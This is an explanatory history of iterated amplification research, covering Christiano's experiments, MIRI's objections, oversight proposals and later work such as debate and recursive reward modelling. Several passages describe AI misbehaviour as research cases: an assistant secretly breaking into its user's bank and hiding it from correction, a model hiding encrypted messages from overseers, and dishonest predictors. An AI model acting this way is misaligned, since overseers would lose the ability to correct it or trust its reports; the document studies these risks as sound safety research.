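| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
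| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, for example, the program uses the model to predict the item's position after six, uses it again to predict where an item in that position would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle directly. These lookups were always correct. The model learned small numbers of shuffles first, because the program could work those out without the model, and then built on them to learn larger numbers.

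Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The program answered some questions with the model's help, and the system recorded each split and final answer.
2. A second network learned from these records to imitate the program.
3. This imitator worked with the model to answer many more questions.
4. The model learned to predict the resulting answers in one step.

The imitator was meant to reduce the work for the person who would eventually replace the program. Both networks were transformers. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64, and became harder whenever the model matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

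The team compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce its own training answers. The team wanted to come close to supervised learning with less information, and did not expect to beat it.

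Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 requests to the program. The difference mattered little in the experiment, because a computer can easily produce correct answers to these problems, but it would matter a great deal if a person had to supply every example. Christiano and his co-authors expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting than these did, but still thought learning to split a task would usually be easier than learning the whole task from examples.

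The results also show how errors build up. The model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was a little less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier questions they depended on, because the team needed several of those easier answers to be correct. If two answers are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 96% of the time. The training kept these losses small enough for the model to keep improving. One precaution was to give the imitator a running average of recent versions of the model instead of the latest version, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

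In the shortest-path task, the program queried the model for a first step, then got a second suggestion, either by querying the model again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both steps were possible, it had the model compare them by distance and kept the closer one. So besides breaking the problem into smaller ones, the program could improve the model's answer by repeating the same question and comparing the results, much as AlphaGo Zero's search compares moves.

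The experiment left the hardest parts of the proposal untested. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy ways they would do it. The hand-written program split every problem in a way the team knew would work. They had also chosen training questions that already covered all the necessary subquestions, which the designers of a practical system would have to work out themselves. The model learned only by imitation, although the team suspected that many important uses would require learning from rewards.

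The experiment also did not test whether amplification or distillation preserves alignment. Each puzzle had one right answer, so a wrong answer showed a lack of ability and revealed nothing about the model's aims. OpenAI described the work as in its "very early stages". It had left real people out to avoid complications but planned to use them later.

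## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to, and did that end work on amplification?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested the name HCH, doubted that the induction behind amplification could work. He wrote up his objections in March 2018, and MIRI published them in May, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a misunderstanding, but he called the difficulties severe because he could not find a version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once.

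### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that the room understands no Chinese because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese anyway, but he concluded that if the whole understands something the person inside does not, the person's good intentions don't control what it does. The person could not even use the room to order the food they like. In the same way, a crowd of kind people could operate a computer by hand, each following one small rule, and their kindness would not affect what the program did.

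Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but he thought misalignment has to come from a process in the system that searches for or selects harmful results. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them into a more capable system without introducing one, and repeat.

One reader objected that human organisations already suffer from employees who pursue their own ends. Christiano replied that human employees bring evolved interests to their work. He also listed ways that harmful optimisation could still get into his scheme. People might knowingly run a dangerous search to keep up with competitors, some ideas might spread among the copies only because they were good at spreading, and a copy might occasionally start pursuing a bad end by itself. He believed there were plausible ways to deal with these problems, but said he was still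 struggling with them. He had therefore stated more exactly what success required, but had not shown that anyone could achieve it.

### Whether many short thoughts can replace a long one

Christiano needed many examples of people at work, so each person could work only briefly, perhaps for a day. Yudkowsky asked how copies of an agent that knows arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stops could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design. He suspected that the copies could succeed only by mechanically running an AI program that none of them understood, in which case their alignment would again not affect the result.

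Christiano had set himself a similar test in 2016, involving the textbook on general relativity. He suggested settling the disagreement by experiment, and asked Yudkowsky to specify more precisely which tasks he expected amplification to fail at.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working for a week each and one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. His questioner thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week. A scientist with a week can learn what earlier ones discovered and still have time to add to it, but ten minutes is too short for that, so the knowledge has to be spread over people who act as "human transistors". Another reader thought that on hard problems, catching up might take the whole week.

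Christiano answered that knowledge can be divided too. One person could track one condition a theory must satisfy and a second person could track another, while everyone else refers to "the theory that satisfies both". He accepted that a skill stored in one person's brain might be impossible to extract in small pieces, but thought the system could relearn it from data. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years that people could split such tasks fairly.

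### Imperfect copies and perfect ones

Yudkowsky very much liked one part of the proposal, the idea of using an exact copy of a trustworthy person. He argued that it is normally much easier to train a system to do a task than to train it to do that task and nothing else. For example, developers can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is far harder to check that the program doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy would avoid this problem because it would have only the properties that the person has.

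An inexact copy of a person might not keep that person's good qualities, and much depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would have trusted a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent. He would not have trusted a copy that merely seemed human to a human judge, because it could do anything the judge couldn't detect. Amplification also needs copies of teams that are themselves made of copies, so the person's good qualities would have to survive imperfect copying more than once.

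Christiano said he didn't expect perfect imitation and had two other defences in mind. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer understands the model's reasoning well enough to notice harmful side effects. The second was a set of methods for finding situations where the model would behave badly, or proving that there were none. He hoped that with both in place, a poor copy would be clumsy but not malicious. He called both problems hard, and told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

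Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about training in general, not just imitation. Yudkowsky often compared training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but never gave them that aim. Christiano replied in the comments that nothing in evolution worked to prevent this, whereas developers can train on cases where the intended aim and its rivals lead to different behaviour, and can use an overseer almost as capable as the model. He thought training a model to accept correction was more like breeding animals for docility than breeding them to care about one precise goal. These are real differences from evolution, but his reply leaves open whether the precautions would catch a model that behaves well only during training.

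Yudkowsky's last main argument was that imitating a person exactly is itself a superhuman task. A Go program that copies a historical master's style well enough to fool a scholar is harder to build than one that beats the master. A system able to copy a person exactly would probably be more intelligent than anyone alive, so developers would need a very powerful system they could trust before they could begin amplification.

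In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described a possible way round this. Developers would train perhaps a million different predictors, enough that at least one was likely to be honest. Where the predictors disagreed, the developers would check their answers against a real person's and discard the predictors that did badly.

Yudkowsky estimated the cost. Suppose a team of copies exchanges a quadrillion messages, and corrupting a billion of them is enough to do harm. A dishonest predictor then has to move only one millionth of its probability from true messages to corrupt ones. Each check against a real person lowers its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by about one part in a million. After a million checks, the odds have fallen to

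(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

of their starting value. It takes about seven million checks to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor. Some of the million predictors would also get lucky, so he doubled the figure to 14 million. At one day of a person's time per check, that is about 38,000 years of work, and he suspected it might be needed for each bad predictor.

Christiano guessed that a clever method would need only a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about large groups of predictors, partly because he thought even a million would be too few. He agreed that making AI a million times slower was unacceptable, and considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. That left informed oversight and the search for bad behaviour, and nobody had solved either.

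### Where the exchange stopped

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned system "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano largely accepted the list of difficulties but disagreed about how hard they were, and he thought most of them would affect any approach based on machine learning. MIRI's more theoretical research looked to him like a way of postponing them.

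They never agreed on an experiment that would decide between them. In a further exchange that July, below Zhu's FAQ, Christiano tried to put numbers on part of the dispute. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods, once they worked, would keep working on stronger systems without much new effort. He believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that they would not. Both men could hold these views and still expect trouble, and Christiano said that even if he was wrong about this, he would still be far from MIRI's overall position.

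Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had earlier explained the wider disagreement by listing the intuitions on each side. In the view she attributed to MIRI, intelligence looks messy only because people are confused about it. If researchers cleared up the confusion, they could design a system and understand why it behaved as it did. Christiano's intuition was that most technical problems are either solvable or impossible for a reason that someone can find. He therefore wanted to take whatever methods made AI powerful and look for an aligned version of each, until he either succeeded or found out what prevented it.

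Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat persuasive and remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. If it failed, she expected it would be because building one good system is much easier than finding a way to turn any system at all into a good one. She also thought the two approaches could work together. MIRI's kind of theory could supply a sound but impossibly slow way of reasoning, and Christiano's training method could produce a fast approximation of it.

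### Wei Dai's dilemma

Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety, raised a related objection in April 2018. Christiano worried that a clever input could manipulate the person reading it, so he proposed showing each person only a small piece of a problem, so that they handled nothing more complicated than a very large set of common queries. Dai (2018) argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people who saw only these pieces could no longer judge what would be helpful.

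Dai compared the overseers to translators, who can't use much of their knowledge if they see one word at a time instead of a whole sentence in context. He thought people's sense of how to help someone and keep that person in control works in much the same way. Overseers limited to small pieces would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities, while larger pieces would preserve their judgement but expose them to manipulation. Having the system learn the missing knowledge from other people later would involve the same trade-off.

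Dai gave the example of an assistant that is asked to make money and secretly breaks into its user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano classed this as incompetence, but as a failure of corrigibility if the assistant hid the break-in because it expected to be corrected. He hoped that small pieces would be enough to teach a system to avoid such deliberate evasion, and that it would understand people better as it was amplified.

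Dai then added a note that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" and took some of the blame for the confusion, admitting that he had no simple definition of the word. This is a weakness in his reply, because he was relying on corrigibility to make small errors shrink over the rounds, and it is hard to test whether people can teach a property in small pieces before anyone can define it exactly.

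Dai also asked why people were needed at all if they were only carrying out mechanical steps, since a programmer could write those steps as a program. Christiano answered that the program might be far too slow to use, and that amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He gave this outcome about a 50% chance if amplification worked at all, which brought him close to the combination Taylor had suggested.

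### Whether the objections changed his plans

Christiano had asked for this kind of criticism in March 2018, when he offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $5,000 to Dai for the post on corrigibility and the discussion around it. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for arguing that a system built from many small, protected steps can still run any program hidden in its input, even if nobody manipulates any individual step. William S received $2,000 for explaining a constraint that would make people less optimistic about the design.

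The most direct evidence that the critics influenced Christiano comes from a discussion in which he said the contest had clarified his thinking and named earlier criticisms that had changed parts of his plan. A comment by Dai had forced him to lower his goals for protecting the system against manipulation. Arguments from Taylor and others at MIRI had made him pessimistic about using many predictors to check one another. But he wrote that "the scheme overall survives", in a slightly different form.

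The dates also suggest that MIRI's objections did not end the work. Christiano and his colleagues released their amplification experiment in October 2018, five months after Yudkowsky's post, and Christiano began collecting his essays into a sequence that autumn. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was still relatively optimistic about amplification. MIRI thought that proposals like his obscured the central difficulty of alignment, but he was not yet convinced that there was one. He left OpenAI almost three years after Yudkowsky's post.

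MIRI had meanwhile worked on some of the same problems. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed eight research topics, including robust human imitation and informed oversight, and said that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of them. They considered "do what a trusted human would have done" a plausible goal for a machine, but warned that copying an engineer might be much harder than training a machine to do engineering, an early form of Yudkowsky's 2018 argument.

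To illustrate the problem of informed oversight, Taylor and colleagues described a system that draws pictures of cats and might hide encrypted messages in them. An overseer without the key can't tell whether a picture contains a message, however intelligent the overseer is. They discussed Christiano's suggestion of training a system to produce a report along with each action, so that a novel, for example, would come with a list of the books it had borrowed from. They didn't know what form of report would expose every kind of misbehaviour.

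MIRI's interest in amplification continued after the 2018 exchange. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at MIRI, listed iterated amplification among the "major contenders". He judged each proposal partly on whether it gave the system the right objective and partly on whether the trained system would adopt that objective. The second test takes up Yudkowsky's worry about what training produces, but Hubinger used it to compare the proposals.

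### Other reasons for the decline

Slow experimental progress is a more plausible cause than the critique alone. Two years after Christiano forecast good demonstrations, a reader asked whether any had appeared. Christiano replied that work on easier questions, such as physics problems, was making reasonable progress, though it was "much slower than I had hoped". Yudkowsky would have predicted this result, at least partly. But Christiano said the delay had mostly changed his views about people, institutions and getting things done, so he did not treat it as proof that thought is hard to split into parts. Researchers working on debate, a related method, also ran into "obfuscated arguments", long chains of reasoning in which nobody can find the flaw.

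Language models may also have contributed to the decline of work on amplification. By the time of the 2018 experiment, the loop had succeeded only on small puzzles, and within a few years developers had general models they could train directly on human feedback. According to Filan, Christiano's job at OpenAI also moved towards language models. But the evidence that language models were a cause is mostly timing, and capable ones could equally have made amplification easier to test.

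The best-supported explanation is that Christiano wanted to work on a different kind of problem. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held shortly after he left OpenAI in 2021, he said he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical research on alignment, and that he had generally expected to return to it. This explains why he changed his work better than it explains why his next programme centred on how an overseer can find out what a model knows. The critics may have had some indirect influence on that choice, because Yudkowsky's questions had pushed him to say how much of his plan depended on informed oversight, but he had been writing about that problem since at least 2016.

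## Which amplification-era proposals did nobody take up?

Alongside iterated amplification, Christiano made smaller proposals, most of them meant to fix a weakness in it. Three of the seven below seem to have lapsed: reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution. The other four either turned into something else or continued for a while with a few people working on them.

| Proposal | Problem | What became of it |
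|---|---|---|
| ALBA | How to train a series of ever more capable aligned agents, starting from a human | Became iterated amplification |
| Reliability amplification | A team of copies fails more often than one copy | Lapsed |
| Security amplification | Some inputs make every copy fail | Lapsed |
| Meta-execution | How copies can reason together when none of them sees the whole problem | Lapsed |
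| Informed oversight | The overseer may not know what the model knows | One outside attempt, then a later question |
| Universality | What it means for an overseer to know everything the model knows | Others explained it, then a later question |
| Learning the prior | Models draw different lessons from data than people would | Others worked on it until 2022 |

### ALBA

ALBA (2016) was an early, fully specified version of the amplification loop. In his notes to *alba*, Christiano explained that he wrote the code to make the scheme precise and ran it with mocked-up AI instead of real learning systems. He called the system theoretical and listed "a number of deal-breaking problems".

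An outside critique, also titled *ALBA*, judged the proposal good in practice but doubted that an agent could stay "aligned" as its capacity grew. Its example is a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people can imagine. A more capable agent can create circumstances nobody imagined, where "aligned" may have no settled meaning.

By 2018, Yudkowsky was treating ALBA and iterated amplification as two descriptions of one approach. The scheme remained in use after people stopped calling it ALBA.

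### Three copies and a vote

Combining copies makes failures more likely. If each copy has a 1% chance of behaving badly, a team that needs all ten of its copies to behave well fails almost 10% of the time. In October 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification to bring the failure rate back down. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

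Suppose each copy fails independently with probability 0.1, and the group fails only when at least two of the three do. The probability of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

A vote among three such groups, with nine copies in all, fails with a probability of only about 0.0023.

These gains disappear if the copies fail together. Suppose a copy still fails 10% of the time, but half of its failures come from inputs that make every copy fail. A majority of three then fails about 5.8% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 5%. If all the failures come from such inputs, the vote fails as often as a single copy. Voting can also make errors more likely, since a majority of three gets a question wrong about 65% of the time if each copy independently gets it wrong 60% of the time.

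Christiano knew this, and in *universality and security amplification* he imagined that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could handle that, because two of them would rarely have the urge at once. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade every copy that saw it.

Even independent failures are harder to outvote here than in ordinary computing. Engineers have long been able to run a calculation three times and take the majority answer because correct runs agree, but Christiano's agents choose among many acceptable actions. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies pick at random and can't recognise each other's good answers, no vote will lower the 1% error rate. When a task needs a long plan, three sensible first steps may belong to three different plans,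 and once the group picks one, it depends on the copy that understands that plan. The copies also have to be about equally capable, or one clever bad copy could steer the other two.

Discussion makes the group more reliable but less capable, because it takes up time the copies could have spent thinking. Christiano hoped that alternating the two kinds of amplification would improve both reliability and ability. Suppose one round of capability amplification adds three units of ability and makes failures ten times more likely, while one round of reliability amplification removes four units and makes failures 100 times rarer. Two capability rounds and one reliability round would then add two units of ability and leave the failure rate unchanged. If the reliability round removed seven units, the same cycle would reduce ability. He thought a favourable balance was quite plausible but "definitely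 not a sure thing".

Christiano added the voting scheme to the ALBA code, which let him move one problem from the list of things that "will fail" to the list of those that need improvement. His October 2016 essay seems to be his last substantial text on the idea. Voting is much older than the proposal, so its use in later systems is not evidence that anyone took up his proposal.

### Hiding the question from the people answering it

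Christiano proposed security amplification to handle inputs that make every copy of an agent fail. Each round was supposed to make such inputs harder to find, until nobody could find one in practice. His example was an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group of copies has to protect itself without discovering the phrase, because an attacker may be cleverer than anyone in the group.

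He planned to do this with meta-execution, which turns a question into a tree of short messages that point to one another. Each copy sees only a few messages. It can open another message, start a new copy, question a copy or send back an answer. One copy would handle a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]" while others looked at single words, so none would read the sentence containing the dangerous phrase. Copies can identify a letter by asking yes-or-no questions about its numerical code, such as whether it is zero or whether it is even.

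In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to state the hope mathematically. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person, asked to pick a question at random, picks Q. The complexity of the question is then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so rarer questions count as more complex. If copies can keep splitting complex questions into less complex ones until all the pieces are safe, then an attack on the group has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. "When did [a] happen?" can be less complex than "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", because it also comes up in answering many other questions. If each question has 16 parts, he calculated, each part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Someone who saw only that part would then have at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole question.

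He also estimated how simple a question must be to be safe. Someone who invents a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for weaknesses would find them at least ten to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, so testing whether 100 million random questions contained an attack seemed feasible. He felt fairly safe relying on a careful overseer to withstand that many questions, but quite unsafe if the number was 10³⁰.

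The protection makes the system less capable, as Dai's comparison with translators suggested. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds the system might know no French and have to recommend a dictionary, as long as the weakened overseers could still build arbitrarily capable groups and learn the missing skills from outside.

Christiano wrote that his measure of complexity could not be the right one, and invited others to take up the analysis. No one seems to have done so. A forum reader who later searched for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing reference in three years. Christiano added a note to his essay on security amplification, saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

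### Informed oversight

Informed oversight, one of the two defences Christiano had named to Yudkowsky, did attract outside work. Christiano illustrated the problem with a model that writes an essay using a large library, but whose overseer can check only a few of the books for plagiarism.

William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposed making up for rare detection with heavy penalties, as Jeremy Bentham had recommended for criminal law in 1789. To check a model's essay for plagiarism, the overseer compares it with a random selection of books. If plagiarism gains the model one point and the check catches it once in 1,000 times, a penalty of 2,000 points takes away two points on average, so the model scores higher by working honestly.

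Saunders found a flaw in this simple version. A model that can't read the whole library can't check whether its essay resembles some other book, so it may avoid Shakespeare, about whom so many people have written, and write about an obscure blog post instead. The penalty also favours offences that are hard to detect. Saunders's improved version adjusts the penalty according to the probability of detection, which the overseer would have to estimate. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* also outlined an experiment in which a model removes a sensitive detail from some data and an overseer tries to recover it.

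This counts as an extension because it changes the procedure. Saunders developed it with feedback from a MIRI summer programme. But it was mainly Christiano who continued to work on informed oversight. He returned to it in 2019 and, in a discussion, defined it as the ability to work out everything an agent knows about how good a proposed action is. His next programme, eliciting latent knowledge, addresses a broader version of the same problem.

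### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asked what it would take for an overseer to know everything a model knows. He wanted the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the model but better informed on every subject.

It can't be more accurate every time, because even a badly informed model makes lucky guesses. Christiano therefore defined the idea through the trust of a third party. Let 𝔼 stand for the expectations of the person judging, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the model's. The overseer "dominates" the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

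𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose the overseer gives a bridge a 2% chance of collapsing and the model gives it 30%. If the overseer dominates the model from an engineer's point of view, the engineer will still put the chance at 2% after hearing both numbers.

To apply the definition, someone has to say what a model believes. An observer who assumes that a chess program is trying to win might infer from its moves how much it values a pawn, but one who assumes that it is trying to play like a human might infer something else. The overseer has to be better informed than the model under every "reasonable" interpretation, and Christiano could only give examples of reasonable ones. The definition also depends on who is judging. Google's engineers might conclude that their system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. Christiano called the definition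 preliminary and hoped for better ones.

A universal overseer would solve informed oversight, because the model would know nothing that the overseer didn't. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, and Hubinger both considered universality one of the most exciting ideas of recent years. Shah summarised six of Christiano's posts on it, and Hubinger wrote a response. Another researcher later published a long explanation after noticing that almost nobody else was discussing it.

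That explanation mostly clarifies Christiano's definition, so it is weak evidence that anyone continued the work. But its author argued that a universal overseer could spot deception and extract information that a model would otherwise not report, which is close to the aim of eliciting latent knowledge. The formal definition had no clear successor, but the question behind it became central to Christiano's next programme.

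### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed "learning the prior" in 2020. Developers can train a model only on questions whose answers people can check, but they also want it to answer questions people can't check. A model that answers the first kind perfectly may generalise to the second in a way no person would.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network may learn to label a photograph "husky" if its lower half is white. People would prefer the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

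The scheme searches for a body of background knowledge, z, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known data. In symbols, it looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is how likely people think z is before seeing the data, x is a photograph and y is its label. The two rules about huskies fit the training photographs equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If people consider the wolf rule 1,000 times more plausible, the first term decides in its favour. People then use the chosen z to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them. People make the leap from snow to grass, and the model only has to fill in similar cases.

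Barnes renamed the idea imitative generalisation and mainly set out to explain a simplified version of it. Barnes also discussed in detail one variant in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, and warned that the notes could be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would fit the training data just as well, so people would have to spot the wrong label from the network's structure. The write-up is at most a small extension of the idea, by a colleague. BlueDot Impact brought it to new readers by releasing a narrated version for its AI Safety Fundamentals course. Barnes was modest about the proposal and later said on AXRP that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work.

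The clearer successor is Geoffrey Irving's *Learning the smooth prior*, published in April 2022. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written for a research training programme, examines the problems Irving raised. If z is as large as a library, people can read only small pieces of it, perhaps chosen by another model. A few pieces may be enough to label one photograph, but judging how plausible z is as a whole is much harder.

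Irving thought that z would probably be the network's own weights, the numbers it learns in training. Christiano had likewise decided, about a year after his original post, that z would have to reflect the structure of the network it was meant to replace. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the scheme might then reduce to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. So other people continued this proposal by name for about two years, but only in writing.

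### An offer to pay for help

Christiano had tried to recruit researchers well before this. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), he offered about $120,000 that year for independent work, at $10,000 a month. An application could be a single paragraph, and he alone would decide. He expected to support topics outside the usual machine learning research, or people with unusual backgrounds.

His list of 20 topics, which he also circulated separately as *AI alignment topics*, includes informed oversight, amplification and "universality", though under universality he asked which processes are strong enough to be said to have values. He doesn't name reliability amplification, security amplification or meta-execution, although he asks for worst-case guarantees in one entry.

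By August 2017 Christiano had allocated $70,000 over two rounds. In the first, he awarded $20,000 to Peter Scheyer and $10,000 each to Chris Pasek and Ryan Carey, though he had not yet paid Carey. The document dates this round to October 2017 in one place and to the previous October in another, so it was probably in 2016. Grantees could also sell him up to half the credit for their finished work. For example, if he valued the results of a $60,000 project at $300,000, the researcher could sell him 30% of the credit for $90,000 and continue working.

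He later stopped making grants. The document doesn't describe what the three recipients worked on, so it doesn't show whether the money advanced any of the seven proposals. The sum was also small for a list of 20 topics, since at his own rate $120,000 would pay one person for a year.

### Why three of them had no heirs

Nobody tested reliability amplification in 2016, partly because the models of the time could not hold the kind of discussion it requires. Nobody returned to it once models could, which the earlier limitation doesn't explain. Meta-execution didn't need a model, because people can play the part of the copies. Christiano had spent part of a summer trying this in a programming project called dwimmer, and it made him more optimistic. He thought practical experience would soon settle many of the open questions.

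All seven proposals appeared mainly as blog posts, some of which were very hard to follow. They probably had fewer readers as a result, but approval direction was also proposed in a blog post, and Google DeepMind took it up ten years later.

A better explanation is that the three lapsed proposals were meant to fix problems with repeated amplification, and few people were building systems that used it. Christiano considered reliability amplification necessary if each new model learned by imitating a team, because each round would otherwise add failures. He thought training with rewards already provided some protection. If an overseer gives a wildly wrong rating 1% of the time, an action's average reward changes by only about 0.01, so the model should still avoid very bad actions. Developers who trained models on human feedback without repeated amplification had much less use for his voting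 scheme.

Christiano's change of direction made this worse. He carried the question behind informed oversight and universality into his next programme, where it no longer depended on amplification. He did not carry over the three repairs, so anyone who wanted to work on one would first have had to revive the scheme it was meant to fix.

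## Who kept developing amplification after he turned to other problems?

The three repairs meant to protect amplification lapsed, but other people kept working on the procedure itself. Researchers split hard questions among people and models, trained models to help overseers, and had models argue before a judge. One company says it trains its products with the whole loop. Christiano trusted the procedure because he hoped each round would start with an aligned model and produce another. Most of his successors kept more of the procedure than of that argument.

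### Ought's trials with people

Ought, the nonprofit studying how well people can split real tasks, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole. In the trial Ought (2020) described, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review rated single steps, and the claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely.

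Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. When judges rated two-level arguments, their combined verdict was right for 34 of 49 claims. Together they accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Calling every claim false would have given 25 correct verdicts. Ought had chosen the cut-offs for these verdicts after seeing the results, and two other settings gave accuracies of only 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

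Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. Wei Dai had expected this kind of loss when he compared overseers to translators who see one word at a time. Requiring every step to pass also means that some true claims are rejected. If judges accept 90% of sound steps, an argument with four independent sound steps passes only about 66% of the time.

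Ought hoped to move on to deeper arguments about whole collections of books, but its results did not show whether two levels worked better than one. Owain Evans, a member of the team, posted a notice on a forum, and a reader later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for alignment schemes of this kind.

Ought replaced the people with language models. It built Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their findings. In 2022, Ought's leaders argued that developers should supervise the steps a system takes to reach its answers, instead of the final results. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought inspected chains of language-model steps, found the step that failed and split it into smaller steps. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on one task, describing the placebo used in a clinical trial. Elicit became a separate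 company the same year.

The safety argument for Ought's work is simpler than Christiano's. Ought kept the steps visible instead of distilling them into one fast model, so it did not have to show that distillation preserves alignment. The resulting system is slower, and a person who reads every step still can't see how the model produced it.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried splitting on a longer task, summarising whole books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* in September 2021, after Christiano had left the company. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered everything. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this without reading the book, because they only needed the text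 the model was summarising at that step.

The team then asked people to read 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. These readers gave about 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people. Many of the other summaries listed events without connecting them. Splitting a book into parts makes this likely, because a detail in the second chapter may matter only in the thirtieth, and nothing in the second chapter alone would show that the summary should include it.

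The experiment showed that people can train a model on a task without checking the finished product. It did not test the rest of Christiano's argument, because a fixed rule divided the books, the model had to work through the whole tree each time, and poor summaries reflected a lack of ability rather than a bad goal. Within two years developers had models that could take in a whole novel at once, which removed the practical reason for splitting the book. However, anyone checking such a model's summary still has to read the novel or get help.

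### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind proposal by Jan Leike and colleagues, centres on giving people help with evaluation. In recursive reward modelling, people train simple assistants with ordinary human feedback, then use them to help judge a harder task. For example, few people could read enough drafts of a fantasy novel to train an agent to write one, but one assistant could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar and a third could follow how the characters develop. The overseer rates the novel with their help, and the trained agent could later assist with an even harder task.

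As in amplification, the model and its overseer improve together. But the assistants help the person evaluate work rather than produce it, and the new model learns from rewards instead of imitating a team. The scheme therefore depends on work being easier to evaluate than to do, and on the assistants not misleading the person.

Leike moved to OpenAI, which said in 2022 that its work on helping people evaluate models was based mainly on recursive reward modelling. That year a team there led by William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's trial, trained models to critique summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and a later study of critiques of computer code. The critiques helped people find flaws, but the models also made up problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own output was harder to criticise, so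 it is uncertain whether the critic or the model being criticised gains more as models grow.

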